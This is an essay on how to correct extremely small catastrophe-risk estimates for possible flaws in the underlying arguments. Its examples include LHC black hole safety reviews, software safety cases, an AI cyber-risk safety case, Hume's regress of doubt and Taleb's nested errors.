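With the LHC, attention shifted to black holes. Physicists had dismissed them in 1999 because gravity between colliding particles is far too weak. On a scale where a black hole needs a value of 1, Jaffe and colleagues estimated the strength of gravity at RHIC to be 10⁻²², and they called anything close to 1 at a foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream".

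Two years later, as Johnson recounts, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes after all. If space has extra dimensions too small for us to notice, gravity could become strong at very short distances. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through *Hawking radiation*, a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it. CERN commissioned further work and in 2008 published a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

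Johnson thinks the pattern could suggest physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. John Ellis, one of CERN's reviewers, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic ray argument always refuted new speculations. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division.

The 1999 assurance about black holes did fail, and a reader who had put the chance of a flaw in it at one in a million would have been badly overconfident. But the later changes can be read more favourably, because they mostly added arguments to the case for safety. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) still gives evaporation as a reason for safety, and the newer work covers the case in which black holes do not evaporate.

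The argument about strangelets also changed. Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for lead collisions at the LHC, which means their argument could only limit the risk to about one in 10,000 per year. They recommended finding a better one. Ellis and colleagues later had measurements from RHIC, which fitted a simple model in which particles emerge from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet is extremely unlikely to form at that temperature. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and have fewer protons and neutrons available to form strangelets, so the LHC should produce even fewer strangelets than RHIC, if they exist at all.

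### Three arguments about black holes

The main work on black holes is Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Ord and colleagues read it as a sequence of three arguments, where each later one matters only if those before it fail.

The paper first gives reasons to expect black holes to decay. If two quarks can combine to form a black hole, quantum mechanics allows the black hole to turn back into ordinary particles, and it should do so in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano admit that Hawking's original derivation used questionable assumptions, but several other derivations reach the same result.

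Most black holes formed from quarks would be electrically charged, because quarks are. If these black holes were stable, those produced by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, inside the Sun. The Earth and Sun have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge quickly. The process that removes the charge relies on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation, so it would be odd for that process to work and Hawking radiation to fail.

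Most of the paper nevertheless assumes that this has happened and estimates how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage. If it is larger, the Earth might be at risk sooner. With six dimensions of space and time, for example, the estimate is tens of thousands of years.

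White dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, rule out the cases of faster growth. They are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes made by cosmic rays. A black hole stopped inside a white dwarf would consume it, in only a few thousand years if there are five or six dimensions, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This evidence covers every distance above about 1.5 nanometres. It overlaps with the slow-growth argument between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a moderate mistake in either calculation wouldn't leave a gap.

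Giddings and Mangano also chose the least favourable assumption wherever they were unsure, including the fastest black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars. This protects against wrong values for the quantities they considered, but not against something missing from the model.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disagreed, arguing in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) that black holes which decayed slowly still posed a risk. Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They considered Plaga's calculation inconsistent and thought their limits would apply even if the calculation were right. Plaga responded to their five objections and kept his conclusion. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker also ruled out a disaster in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008).

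### The expected-deaths test

CERN published no probability of disaster. Its chief scientist told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not that it was very small. Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk the following year. According to Johnson, this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The figure assumes that the model of the star and of the cosmic rays hitting it is right. With a stated estimate that small, only fb would matter.

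Ord and colleagues therefore ask how small fb would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 billion × fb. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

fb < 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They suppose for the sake of argument that only one in 10,000 safety cases of this quality has a serious flaw. Then b must be below 0.15%. They call it "overly bold" to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

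The result depends heavily on the limit. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths for RHIC.

| Limit on expected deaths | b must be below, if f is 1 in 1,000 | b must be below, if f is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650,000 |

Existing policy on other hazards can be much stricter. British rules on nuclear waste call for further reductions until the annual risk of serious harm to a small group is below one in a million. Kent scales this up from about five people to the whole world and gets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too. Some people involved in the RHIC decision preferred to compare the risk with that of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't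 justify adding an avoidable one.

Others have tolerated greater risks. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With over two billion people alive in 1945, that threshold amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The project's technical analysis contained no such probability, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up.

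### The case for a very small fallback probability

Giddings and Mangano supply much of the argument for a low b that Ord and colleagues ask for, though they don't express it as a number. Suppose that their white dwarf argument is worthless. A disaster would still need several unlikely things to be true. Here is an example with invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions above it hold:

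| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Gravity is strong enough for the LHC to make black holes | 1 in 100 |
| The black holes do not evaporate | 1 in 10,000 |
| They lose their electric charge anyway | 1 in 10 |
| Some stay in the Earth and grow fast enough to matter | 1 in 10 |

The product is one in 100 million. Even if the white dwarf argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, fb is only 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to about 0.65 expected deaths. This passes every test in the earlier table.

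The second condition is the most important. A 1% chance that evaporation fails would give 65 expected deaths, which is acceptable under a limit of 1,000 but not under a limit of ten. Giddings and Mangano report that most physicists in the field consider such a failure extremely improbable, if not impossible. There is no obvious reason to think these physicists are wrong by a large factor, but their judgement comes from theory, and nobody had confirmed it by experiment.

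The conditions may also be linked, since a single mistake about gravity at short distances could make several of them true together. And the example covers only black holes, so the full value of b must also include strangelets, vacuum decay and any dangers nobody has thought of. The cosmic ray argument is probably the best evidence against unknown dangers. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic ray collisions have repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. An unknown danger would have to depend on some difference between those collisions and the LHC's, such as the speed of what they produce.

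A value of b well below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable for the LHC. Ord and colleagues were right that the safety report should have argued for such a value explicitly, because readers cannot tell from its conclusion of "no conceivable danger" whether the remaining risk is small enough.

### Years of operation and larger colliders

The LHC has collided protons at high energy since 2010 without destroying the Earth, which is only weak evidence that it is safe. At 95% confidence, fifteen years without a disaster would rule out only a constant annual risk above about 18%. Even that inference is doubtful, because nobody would have survived a disaster to observe it. A stable black hole might also take thousands of years to grow, so one could already be inside the Earth without anybody noticing.

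The experiments themselves are more informative. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that searches at the LHC had found no sign of large extra dimensions or microscopic black holes. This result makes the first condition in the example less likely at the LHC's energy, which lowers b.

Physicists have proposed a proton collider with an energy of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov assessed its safety by calculating how many black holes it might make, what fraction the Earth would trap, and what similar black holes would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars. They also ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge. The 2024 paper's short passage on safety relies on their analysis and reports that, with more than six dimensions, a black hole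 would take longer than the Solar System's lifetime to grow large inside the Earth.

Cosmic rays provide less evidence about the safety of a 100 TeV collider than about the LHC. A cosmic ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, but about 5 × 10¹⁸ to match one at 100 TeV, and particles with that much energy are much rarer. The LHC's failure to find black holes is also less reassuring for the larger machine, because gravity might become strong just above the energies the LHC can reach. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* treats this possibility as an opportunity to discover extra dimensions.

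## How further arguments and checks reduce the correction

A reader who doubts a safety argument can ask for a second, independent one. If both arguments support the same low estimate, the estimate loses its support only if both are flawed. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that this is hopeless because the new argument might be flawed too. They accept that some chance of a flaw always remains, but each independent argument makes it smaller.

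The chance of that is the chance that the first argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that the second is flawed if the first is:

P(¬A₁, ¬A₂) = P(¬A₁) P(¬A₂|¬A₁)

If the flaws are independent, the last term is just the second argument's own flaw probability. Two arguments that are each flawed one time in 1,000 are then both flawed one time in a million. But if they share a tenth of their flaws, perhaps because both rely on the same measurements, a shared flaw occurs one time in 10,000 and invalidates both arguments.

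| Share of flaws in common | Chance that both arguments are flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

A third argument open to the same flaws as the first two would hardly help, because the chance of failure would stay at about one in 10,000. Replacing an assumption that both arguments depend on would help more.

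In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, the flaw probability and the fallback probability are both one in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is about one in a million. A fully independent second argument would reduce it to about two in a billion. If the two arguments shared a tenth of their flaws, the estimate would be about one in 10 million. The fallback probability is still one in 1,000 in both calculations, though it might be higher once two arguments have failed.

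Flaws shared by several arguments can be hard to notice. Ord and colleagues mention five prominent papers on protein structure that were retracted because a data-processing mistake had produced mirror images of the molecules' true structures. Biologists also believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the right number is 46. Arguments that draw on different theories and data are less likely to fail together. In Giddings and Mangano's layered case about black holes, for instance, the evidence from white dwarfs probably adds more than the argument about electric charge, which relies on much the same quantum principles as the argument about evaporation.

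### Software arguments with two legs

Safety engineers faced this problem when they began to trust software with dangerous equipment. They had long used diverse designs, in which different versions of a program do the same job so that a mistake in one need not cause an accident. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether diverse arguments could protect a safety claim in a similar way.

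*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines an argument with two "legs", or separate lines of support. The claim is that a safety system will fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the times it has to act. The first leg is testing. If the system passes 4,602 realistic tests, an engineer can be 99% confident in the claim, provided that the *oracle*, the procedure that judges each response, never mistakes a failure for a success. The second leg is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification.

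The test oracle or the specification might be wrong, and the two errors are probably linked, because someone who misunderstands what the system should do could get both wrong. The proof would then show that the software meets a bad specification, and the software would pass the tests despite the same bad behaviour.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg of the argument alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false. Together they leave 4.5%, a large improvement but still about three times the 1.4% that comes from multiplying the two doubts. In another example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

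Adding a second supporting argument can even lower confidence in a claim. In an extreme example, an engineer starts out 80% confident in a claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together would raise it only to 96.7%.

This happens because the engineer thinks that even software with a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a successful proof is surprising. Littlewood and Wright assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the test results also become much weaker evidence.

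Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search and admit that some of the beliefs in it look unrealistic. It doesn't show that second arguments often do harm. The examples with linked doubts matter more in practice, because they show how badly an analyst could go wrong by just multiplying flaw probabilities.

### Deriving the conservative bound

The worst-case bound from Bloomfield and colleagues requires only the claimed limit y on a system's failure probability and the expert's doubt x about that claim. An engineer can therefore use it without knowing how different kinds of doubt are linked, or much about what happens if the claim is wrong.

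Let q be the system's actual failure probability, which the expert doesn't know. The expert's probability that the system will fail next time is the average of all the possible values of q, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. To find the highest average that fits the expert's statement, make each value as bad as possible:

- The expert gives a probability of 1−x to values below y. In the worst case, all of these are practically equal to y, so they contribute (1−x)y.
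- The expert gives the remaining probability x to values above y. In the worst case, all of these equal 1, so they contribute x.

The probability of failure is therefore at most

(1−x)y + x = x + y − xy

This is the correction formula with b = 1.

Swapping x and y leaves the bound unchanged, so doubt about the claim counts as much as the claimed failure rate. To get a bound below one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

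Assuming that failure is less than certain even in the worst case would lower the bound, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this assumption is harder to defend.

Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates how the bound changes as a system keeps working. In the calculation, an expert starts out 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000.

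| Tests without a failure | Highest probability of failure next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

One successful test rules out the worst case, in which the system always fails, and 50 successes make any high failure rate unlikely. Further tests can't bring the bound below the original 0.05% unless the expert assigns some probability to lower rates, or to the software having no faults.

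Engineers can easily reduce the correction for a reactor's protection software by testing it thousands of times with simulated emergencies. Nobody can run 50 trials of a possible extinction, so the analyst has to test parts of the argument instead.

### Safety cases for AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for judging how far to trust one. In Assurance 2.0, assessors consider whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives attempts to refute it, and what risks remain.

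In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on an argument that an advanced AI model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The argument's main claim, that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", depends on the claims that the model wouldn't give attackers significant help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

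Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence for a seven-component fragment of this case. All seven components had to hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They thought such high confidence would be very hard to justify, especially in claims about the future, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still. If a case had 70 independent components at 99.3% each, the overall confidence would be only 61%.

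Even 95% confidence that an argument is sound isn't much for a catastrophic risk. It leaves up to a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in 100, this would add up to one in 2,000 to the risk.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities of individual claims using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. They used language models in place of the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect but doesn't make the estimates accurate. Models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so agreement among ten models could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

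Barrett and colleagues left open whether anyone could reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms. They still found the exercise useful because it exposed weak points in the argument. They suggested prioritising doubts for investigation by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

Their calculation treats every component as another way for the argument to fail, even though some components are extra evidence for a claim that already has other support. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. These methods give very low confidence to almost any large argument, whatever its structure.

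If two claims deal with separate hazards, the new method weights the confidence in each by its hazard's share of the total risk. If two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim, the analyst multiplies the doubts. For example, testing that leaves a 5% doubt and a separate analysis that leaves 10% would together leave 0.5%. If the two overlap completely, the analyst can rely only on the better one, and the doubt stays at 5%.

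Bloomfield and Rushby also consider an analyst who is only 90% sure that the two pieces of evidence are adequately diverse and independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low if the only worry is that the evidence overlaps, because testing would still give 95% confidence in that case. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 99%. The lower figure makes sense only if the analyst is worried about a problem that would make all the evidence worthless.

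The same report recommends a "chain of confidence" calculation, the formula that Ord and colleagues use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency report for this approach.

### Matching the check to the error

Extra work on an argument helps only if it could reveal the mistake that is actually there. Ord and colleagues recommend repeating the calculations, using independent models, testing predictions against smaller disasters, and setting up opposing teams. Together with machine-checked proof, these cover different errors:

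| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation | Slips and software bugs | A wrong model, or a bug in software that both groups use |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps in the mathematics | A wrong theory, model or specification |
| Testing on smaller events | A model or theory that gives wrong predictions | Effects that appear only in the largest events |
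| An independent model or theory | Mistakes in the first model or theory | Assumptions common to both |
| Opposing teams | Biased choices and missing dangers | Dangers that neither team can imagine |

We can test a model of catastrophes on smaller events. Suppose a model predicts that an industrial accident will kill over 100 people once in 1,000 years and over a million people once in ten million years. Nobody can check the second prediction directly. But if three accidents in the past century each killed over 100 people, that is strong evidence against the model, because under the model the chance of that is only about one in 6,500. It is also a reason to distrust the model's prediction about the largest accidents.

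A good record on small events is weaker evidence because a large accident may involve something that never happens in small ones, such as several plants failing at once. Similarly, the bug in Java's search procedure affected only very large lists.

Opposing teams are better suited to finding omissions. Ord and colleagues describe a blue team that tries to make an objective assessment and a red team of devil's advocates that tries to show there is a danger. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds and revise their models. Barrett and colleagues similarly want people from outside an AI company to look for flaws in its safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

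Ord and colleagues think such methods could often reduce the probability of error "by several orders of magnitude". This is plausible for arithmetic, which separate groups can repeat with different software, but less so for theories and models. Reducing the probability of a flaw from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would require the checks to catch 999 of every 1,000 flaws, and experts with similar training may all overlook the same flaw.

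### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs one step at a time. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The program might have a bug, but it doesn't skip steps that look obvious or become less reliable towards the end of a long proof, as a human referee might.

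This process should catch mistakes like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts, as reported by Retraction Watch. A proof assistant would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if somebody had written the argument out in full for it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI had warned readers of possible errors in results without a formal proof.

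All three manuscripts were withdrawn because of the same mistake, so it would be wrong to count them as three independent failures. Similarly, if three safety arguments relied on the same calculation, one error in it could make all three fail.

OpenAI's changes to 14 other manuscripts were more varied. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that some changes repaired proofs, while others corrected the statement of a result or clarified its assumptions. People using a proof assistant have to state their assumptions, but the software can't check whether they have stated the theorem they meant to prove. That is how errors got into some of the formal translations that Browning and colleagues audited.

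A correct proof of the intended theorem settles a question in pure mathematics, but a risk estimate also has to describe the world. A proof assistant could have confirmed every line of the Castle Bravo designers' yield calculation without revealing that they had left out the lithium-7 reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age could also have passed, because checking the mathematics would not have revealed radioactive heating. A formal check could have caught the Mars Climate Orbiter's mismatch between Imperial and metric units, but only if somebody had written the units into the specification.

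The benefit of a check therefore depends on which part of the argument is in doubt. In the earlier example, doubts of 1% about the theory, 5% about the model and 2% about the calculations gave an 8% chance of a flaw. A machine-checked proof that removed all doubt about the calculations would reduce that chance to about 6%. Checking the algebra again would then not reduce it further, but halving the doubt about the model would reduce it to about 3.5%.

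## Doubts about the correction itself

The argument for correcting an estimate might itself be flawed. Allowing for this requires a further judgement, which might also be wrong, and there is no obvious place to stop. Another worry is that someone who took every possible error seriously might never dare to do anything, because nobody can show with certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world.

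### Hume's argument that doubt wears belief away

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume starts with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. Merchants therefore lay out their accounts to guard against a clerk's errors. A mathematician who has just found a proof should regard it as only probable. He becomes more confident each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends and then other scholars accept it.

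Hume then applies the same doubt to the judgement of reliability. People who estimate how often their reasoning goes wrong may estimate badly, so they should trust their original conclusion a little less. That second judgement is also fallible and calls for another reduction, and so on forever. Hume concludes that the reductions would leave nothing of any belief, however strong it was at first and however small each reduction.

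He didn't think anybody ends up believing nothing. People can no more stop forming judgements than stop breathing, and after one or two rounds the reflections become so strained that they hardly affect what anyone believes. This may be true of people, but it doesn't help an analyst with a written calculation, because a computer could apply the reduction a thousand times without strain.

Many philosophers have thought little of the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Millican writes in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that the argument has recently attracted many defenders, who reject the usual objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability. He thinks a more basic problem is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to start the series of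 reflections.

### What repeated doubt does to a number

Hume's claim that endless reductions leave nothing is false as a general rule of arithmetic. If a reader takes away 10% of their remaining trust in an argument at every level, 90% is left after one level, 81% after two and about 0.5% after 50. The trust does fall towards zero. But if the reductions are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, the result is

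0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 0.89

This endless series of doubts therefore leaves the argument with 89% of its weight. Some weight remains only if the doubts add up to a finite total, as these do, at about 11%. Doubts of 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on shrink at every level but have no finite total, so the argument's weight falls towards zero, though 47% of it would remain after 1,000 levels.

Multiplying the doubts like this also assumes that a mistake at any level leaves no reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose a clerk is 90% sure of a sum, and 90% sure of having judged their reliability correctly. Multiplying gives 81%. But a clerk who has misjudged their reliability may still have added correctly. If clerks who misjudge their reliability still get the sum right 50% of the time, the overall chance is 81% + 5%, or 86%. If they get it right 90% of the time, because they underrate themselves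 as much as they overrate themselves, the second doubt changes nothing. Checking can even increase confidence, as it does for Hume's mathematician.

Repeated doubt cannot lower confidence in every belief at once, because a reader who becomes less confident that a collider is safe must become equally more confident that it is dangerous. Only the weight on a particular argument can fall to zero, and the reader then returns to the fallback probability. With a stated estimate of one in a billion and a fallback of one in 1,000, a constant 10% doubt would eventually raise the estimate to one in 1,000. The shrinking doubts would raise it to about one in 9,000.

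### Applying the correction to itself

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may contain a mistake. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their main example, the correction raises an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Allowing for the 90% doubt gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of the corrected estimate but a hundred times the report's figure. Even a reader who was 99% sure that the method was wrong would get about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 11 times the report's figure.

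A doubt about the correction moves the estimate back towards the report's figure, and a doubt about that doubt moves it towards the correction again, whereas Hume's doubts all weaken the same belief. Suppose a reader thinks the correction has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and so gives it a weight of 90%. If they then allow a 10% chance that this doubt is mistaken, the doubt's weight falls to 9% and the correction's rises to 91%.

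If d is the doubt at every level and w is the correction's weight after one level, its weight after the next is 1 − dw. The weight converges to 1/(1+d) for any d below 1. The table compares this with the two series in which every doubt counts against the original argument.

| Levels of doubt | 10% each time, all against the argument | 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, all against the argument | 10% each time, each against the previous doubt |
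|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 89.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 89.0% | 90.9% |

Even a 90% doubt at every level would leave the correction with a final weight of about 53%, after wide swings along the way. These series are simplified, because a real doubt can be partly right, but they show that endless doubt need not reduce the correction's weight to zero.

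Ord and colleagues consider only the possibility that their method corrects too much, but it might also correct too little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that arguments like the report's are flawed one time in 100, and a 90% chance that they are flawed one time in 1,000. The average flaw probability is then 0.19%, and with the same fallback probability the corrected estimate rises from about one in a million to about 1.9 in a million. A flaw probability should already be an average over all the error rates the reader considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is, so uncertainty about the error rate doesn't require a new level of correction.

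### Errors about errors

Repeated doubt can have a much larger effect when it concerns a number inside a model. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, start with a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is an estimate. The estimate may be too low or too high by a proportion ε, so they replace σ with two equally likely values, σ(1+ε) and σ(1−ε). But ε is an estimate too, so they multiply each value by a further 1+ε or 1−ε, and so on. After n levels there are 2ⁿ equally likely combinations of errors, and the forecast is the average of the resulting bell curves.

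If ε is the same at every level and the curve is centred on zero, the chance of a result above K is

P(X > K) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ C(n,j) Q(K / [σ(1+ε)ʲ(1−ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ])

The sum runs over j, the number of upward errors, from 0 to n. C(n,j) counts the ways to choose which j errors are upward, and Q(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable exceeds its average by more than z standard deviations. The average value of σ doesn't change, but the tails get thicker, meaning that extreme results become more likely, because, as in the sea wall example, a higher σ adds more to their chance than a lower σ takes away.

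The table shows how much 25 levels of error raise the chance of exceeding the average by 3, 5 and 10 standard deviations.

| Distance above the average | Chance with σ known exactly | Increase if ε is 1% | Increase if ε is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 1.09 times | 8.6 times |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1.9 times | 5,300 times |
| 10 standard deviations | about 1 in 10²³ | 3,300 times | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

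The 2019 paper swaps the two error rates when giving these increases, so the enormous ones appear to come from errors of only 1%. Recalculating from the formula gives the values above, which match those in an earlier version, *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012).

The effect is far stronger for rarer events. With errors of 10%, the chance of exceeding ten standard deviations rises from about 1 in 10²³ to about 1 in 36,000. A single level with an error of 10% already raises the chance by a factor of about 3,200, which is enough to make the original figure useless even without the later levels.

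Taleb and Cirillo also show that if the error rate ε stays constant, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows without limit as levels are added, however small the error. Each level multiplies the variance by 1+ε², so with errors of 1% it would take about 6,900 levels to double. If the errors shrink steadily, the variance stays finite. If the first error is 20% and each later error is 90% as large as the one before, the variance rises by only 23%. Extreme results still become more common, and the average fourth power of the deviations, which depends heavily on them, more than triples.

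The result therefore depends on whether the errors shrink, as it did with Hume's reductions. Taleb suggests that they don't in forecasting, and he wants anyone who stops after a few levels to declare that stopping there is an assumption. Millican's point about Hume suggests instead that an analyst needs a reason to add another level. An error of 10% at the 25th level is as much an assumption as an error of zero, and it is hard to say what evidence could support either. Analysts usually have evidence for the first level or two, such as a short record of measurements or a poor record of past estimates, and for remote events those levels can change the answer enormously.

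One of Taleb and Cirillo's examples overstates the correction. Somebody estimates that an event has zero probability, and Taleb and Cirillo infer from a 1% error that the true probability must be above 1%. If the 1% is the chance that the estimate is wrong, the corrected probability would reach 1% only if the event were certain whenever the estimate was wrong. If the event had a one in 1,000 chance in that case, the corrected probability would be one in 100,000.

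Taleb and Cirillo (2025) conclude in *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* that the future is "structurally more extreme than the past". This is reasonable advice for forecasters, who should allow for a wider range of outcomes than a model fitted to past data suggests. But it doesn't follow that the outcomes themselves will be more extreme, just as a river doesn't flood more often because a hydrologist is unsure how much it varies.

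### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues agree that nobody can rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil. But there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so. The expected losses from the two choices cancel out, so the remote possibility of disaster gives no reason to prefer either.

A decision depends on how much an action changes the probability of catastrophe. If somebody thinks the world has a one in a trillion chance of ending in the next minute whether or not they drop a pencil, dropping it adds no risk. The same reasoning applies whenever a person has no more reason to fear one choice than the other, even if the chances are unknown or large.

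This reply doesn't apply to the Large Hadron Collider. Critics had described specific ways that running it might destroy the Earth, but had no comparable account of how leaving it switched off might do so. The possible losses therefore don't cancel automatically, and somebody has to examine the proposed dangers, which may still turn out to be negligible.

Ord and colleagues also say that their method could lead to incorrect conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed, which would be "very big news". This claim is too strong, because a reader could follow decision theory perfectly and still reach a bad conclusion by choosing a fallback probability that is far too high. Giving every unexamined action a 1% chance of destroying the world, for example, would be a mistake about the world, which no change to decision theory would fix.

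### The case for strong confidence

*Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people who worry about overconfidence often correct for it too much. It responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

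Komponisto thinks this test makes people too modest because they imagine getting tired. At one statement every ten seconds, a million would take months, and anybody would slip up eventually. Komponisto suggests instead imagining a computer programmed with one's beliefs that produces all the answers in a few minutes, and asking how many would be wrong.

A computer avoids mistakes caused by tiredness, but it would repeat any mistake in the beliefs programmed into it. If the designers of Castle Bravo had programmed their model of the bomb, the computer would have left out the lithium-7 reaction every time. One commenter imagines a million fresh copies of themselves, each answering a different question, and still expects tens of thousands to be badly overconfident.

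The post is more persuasive when it argues that somebody who thinks a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is too low should be able to explain why the model might be wrong, and not just feel vaguely uneasy about it. It also objects to using old failures such as Lord Kelvin's as evidence against modern science, because scientists have found those mistakes and can avoid repeating them.

Error rates in recent, similar arguments are still a reason for doubt, and learning from past mistakes would have to eliminate almost all such errors to justify the most extreme figures. If the fallback probability is one in 1,000, the flaw probability must be below one in a million to keep the corrected estimate within a factor of two of one in a billion. Starting from a flaw probability of 1%, scientists would have to eliminate 99.99% of the flaws. The accelerator reports avoided Kelvin's mistake but contained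 new ones.

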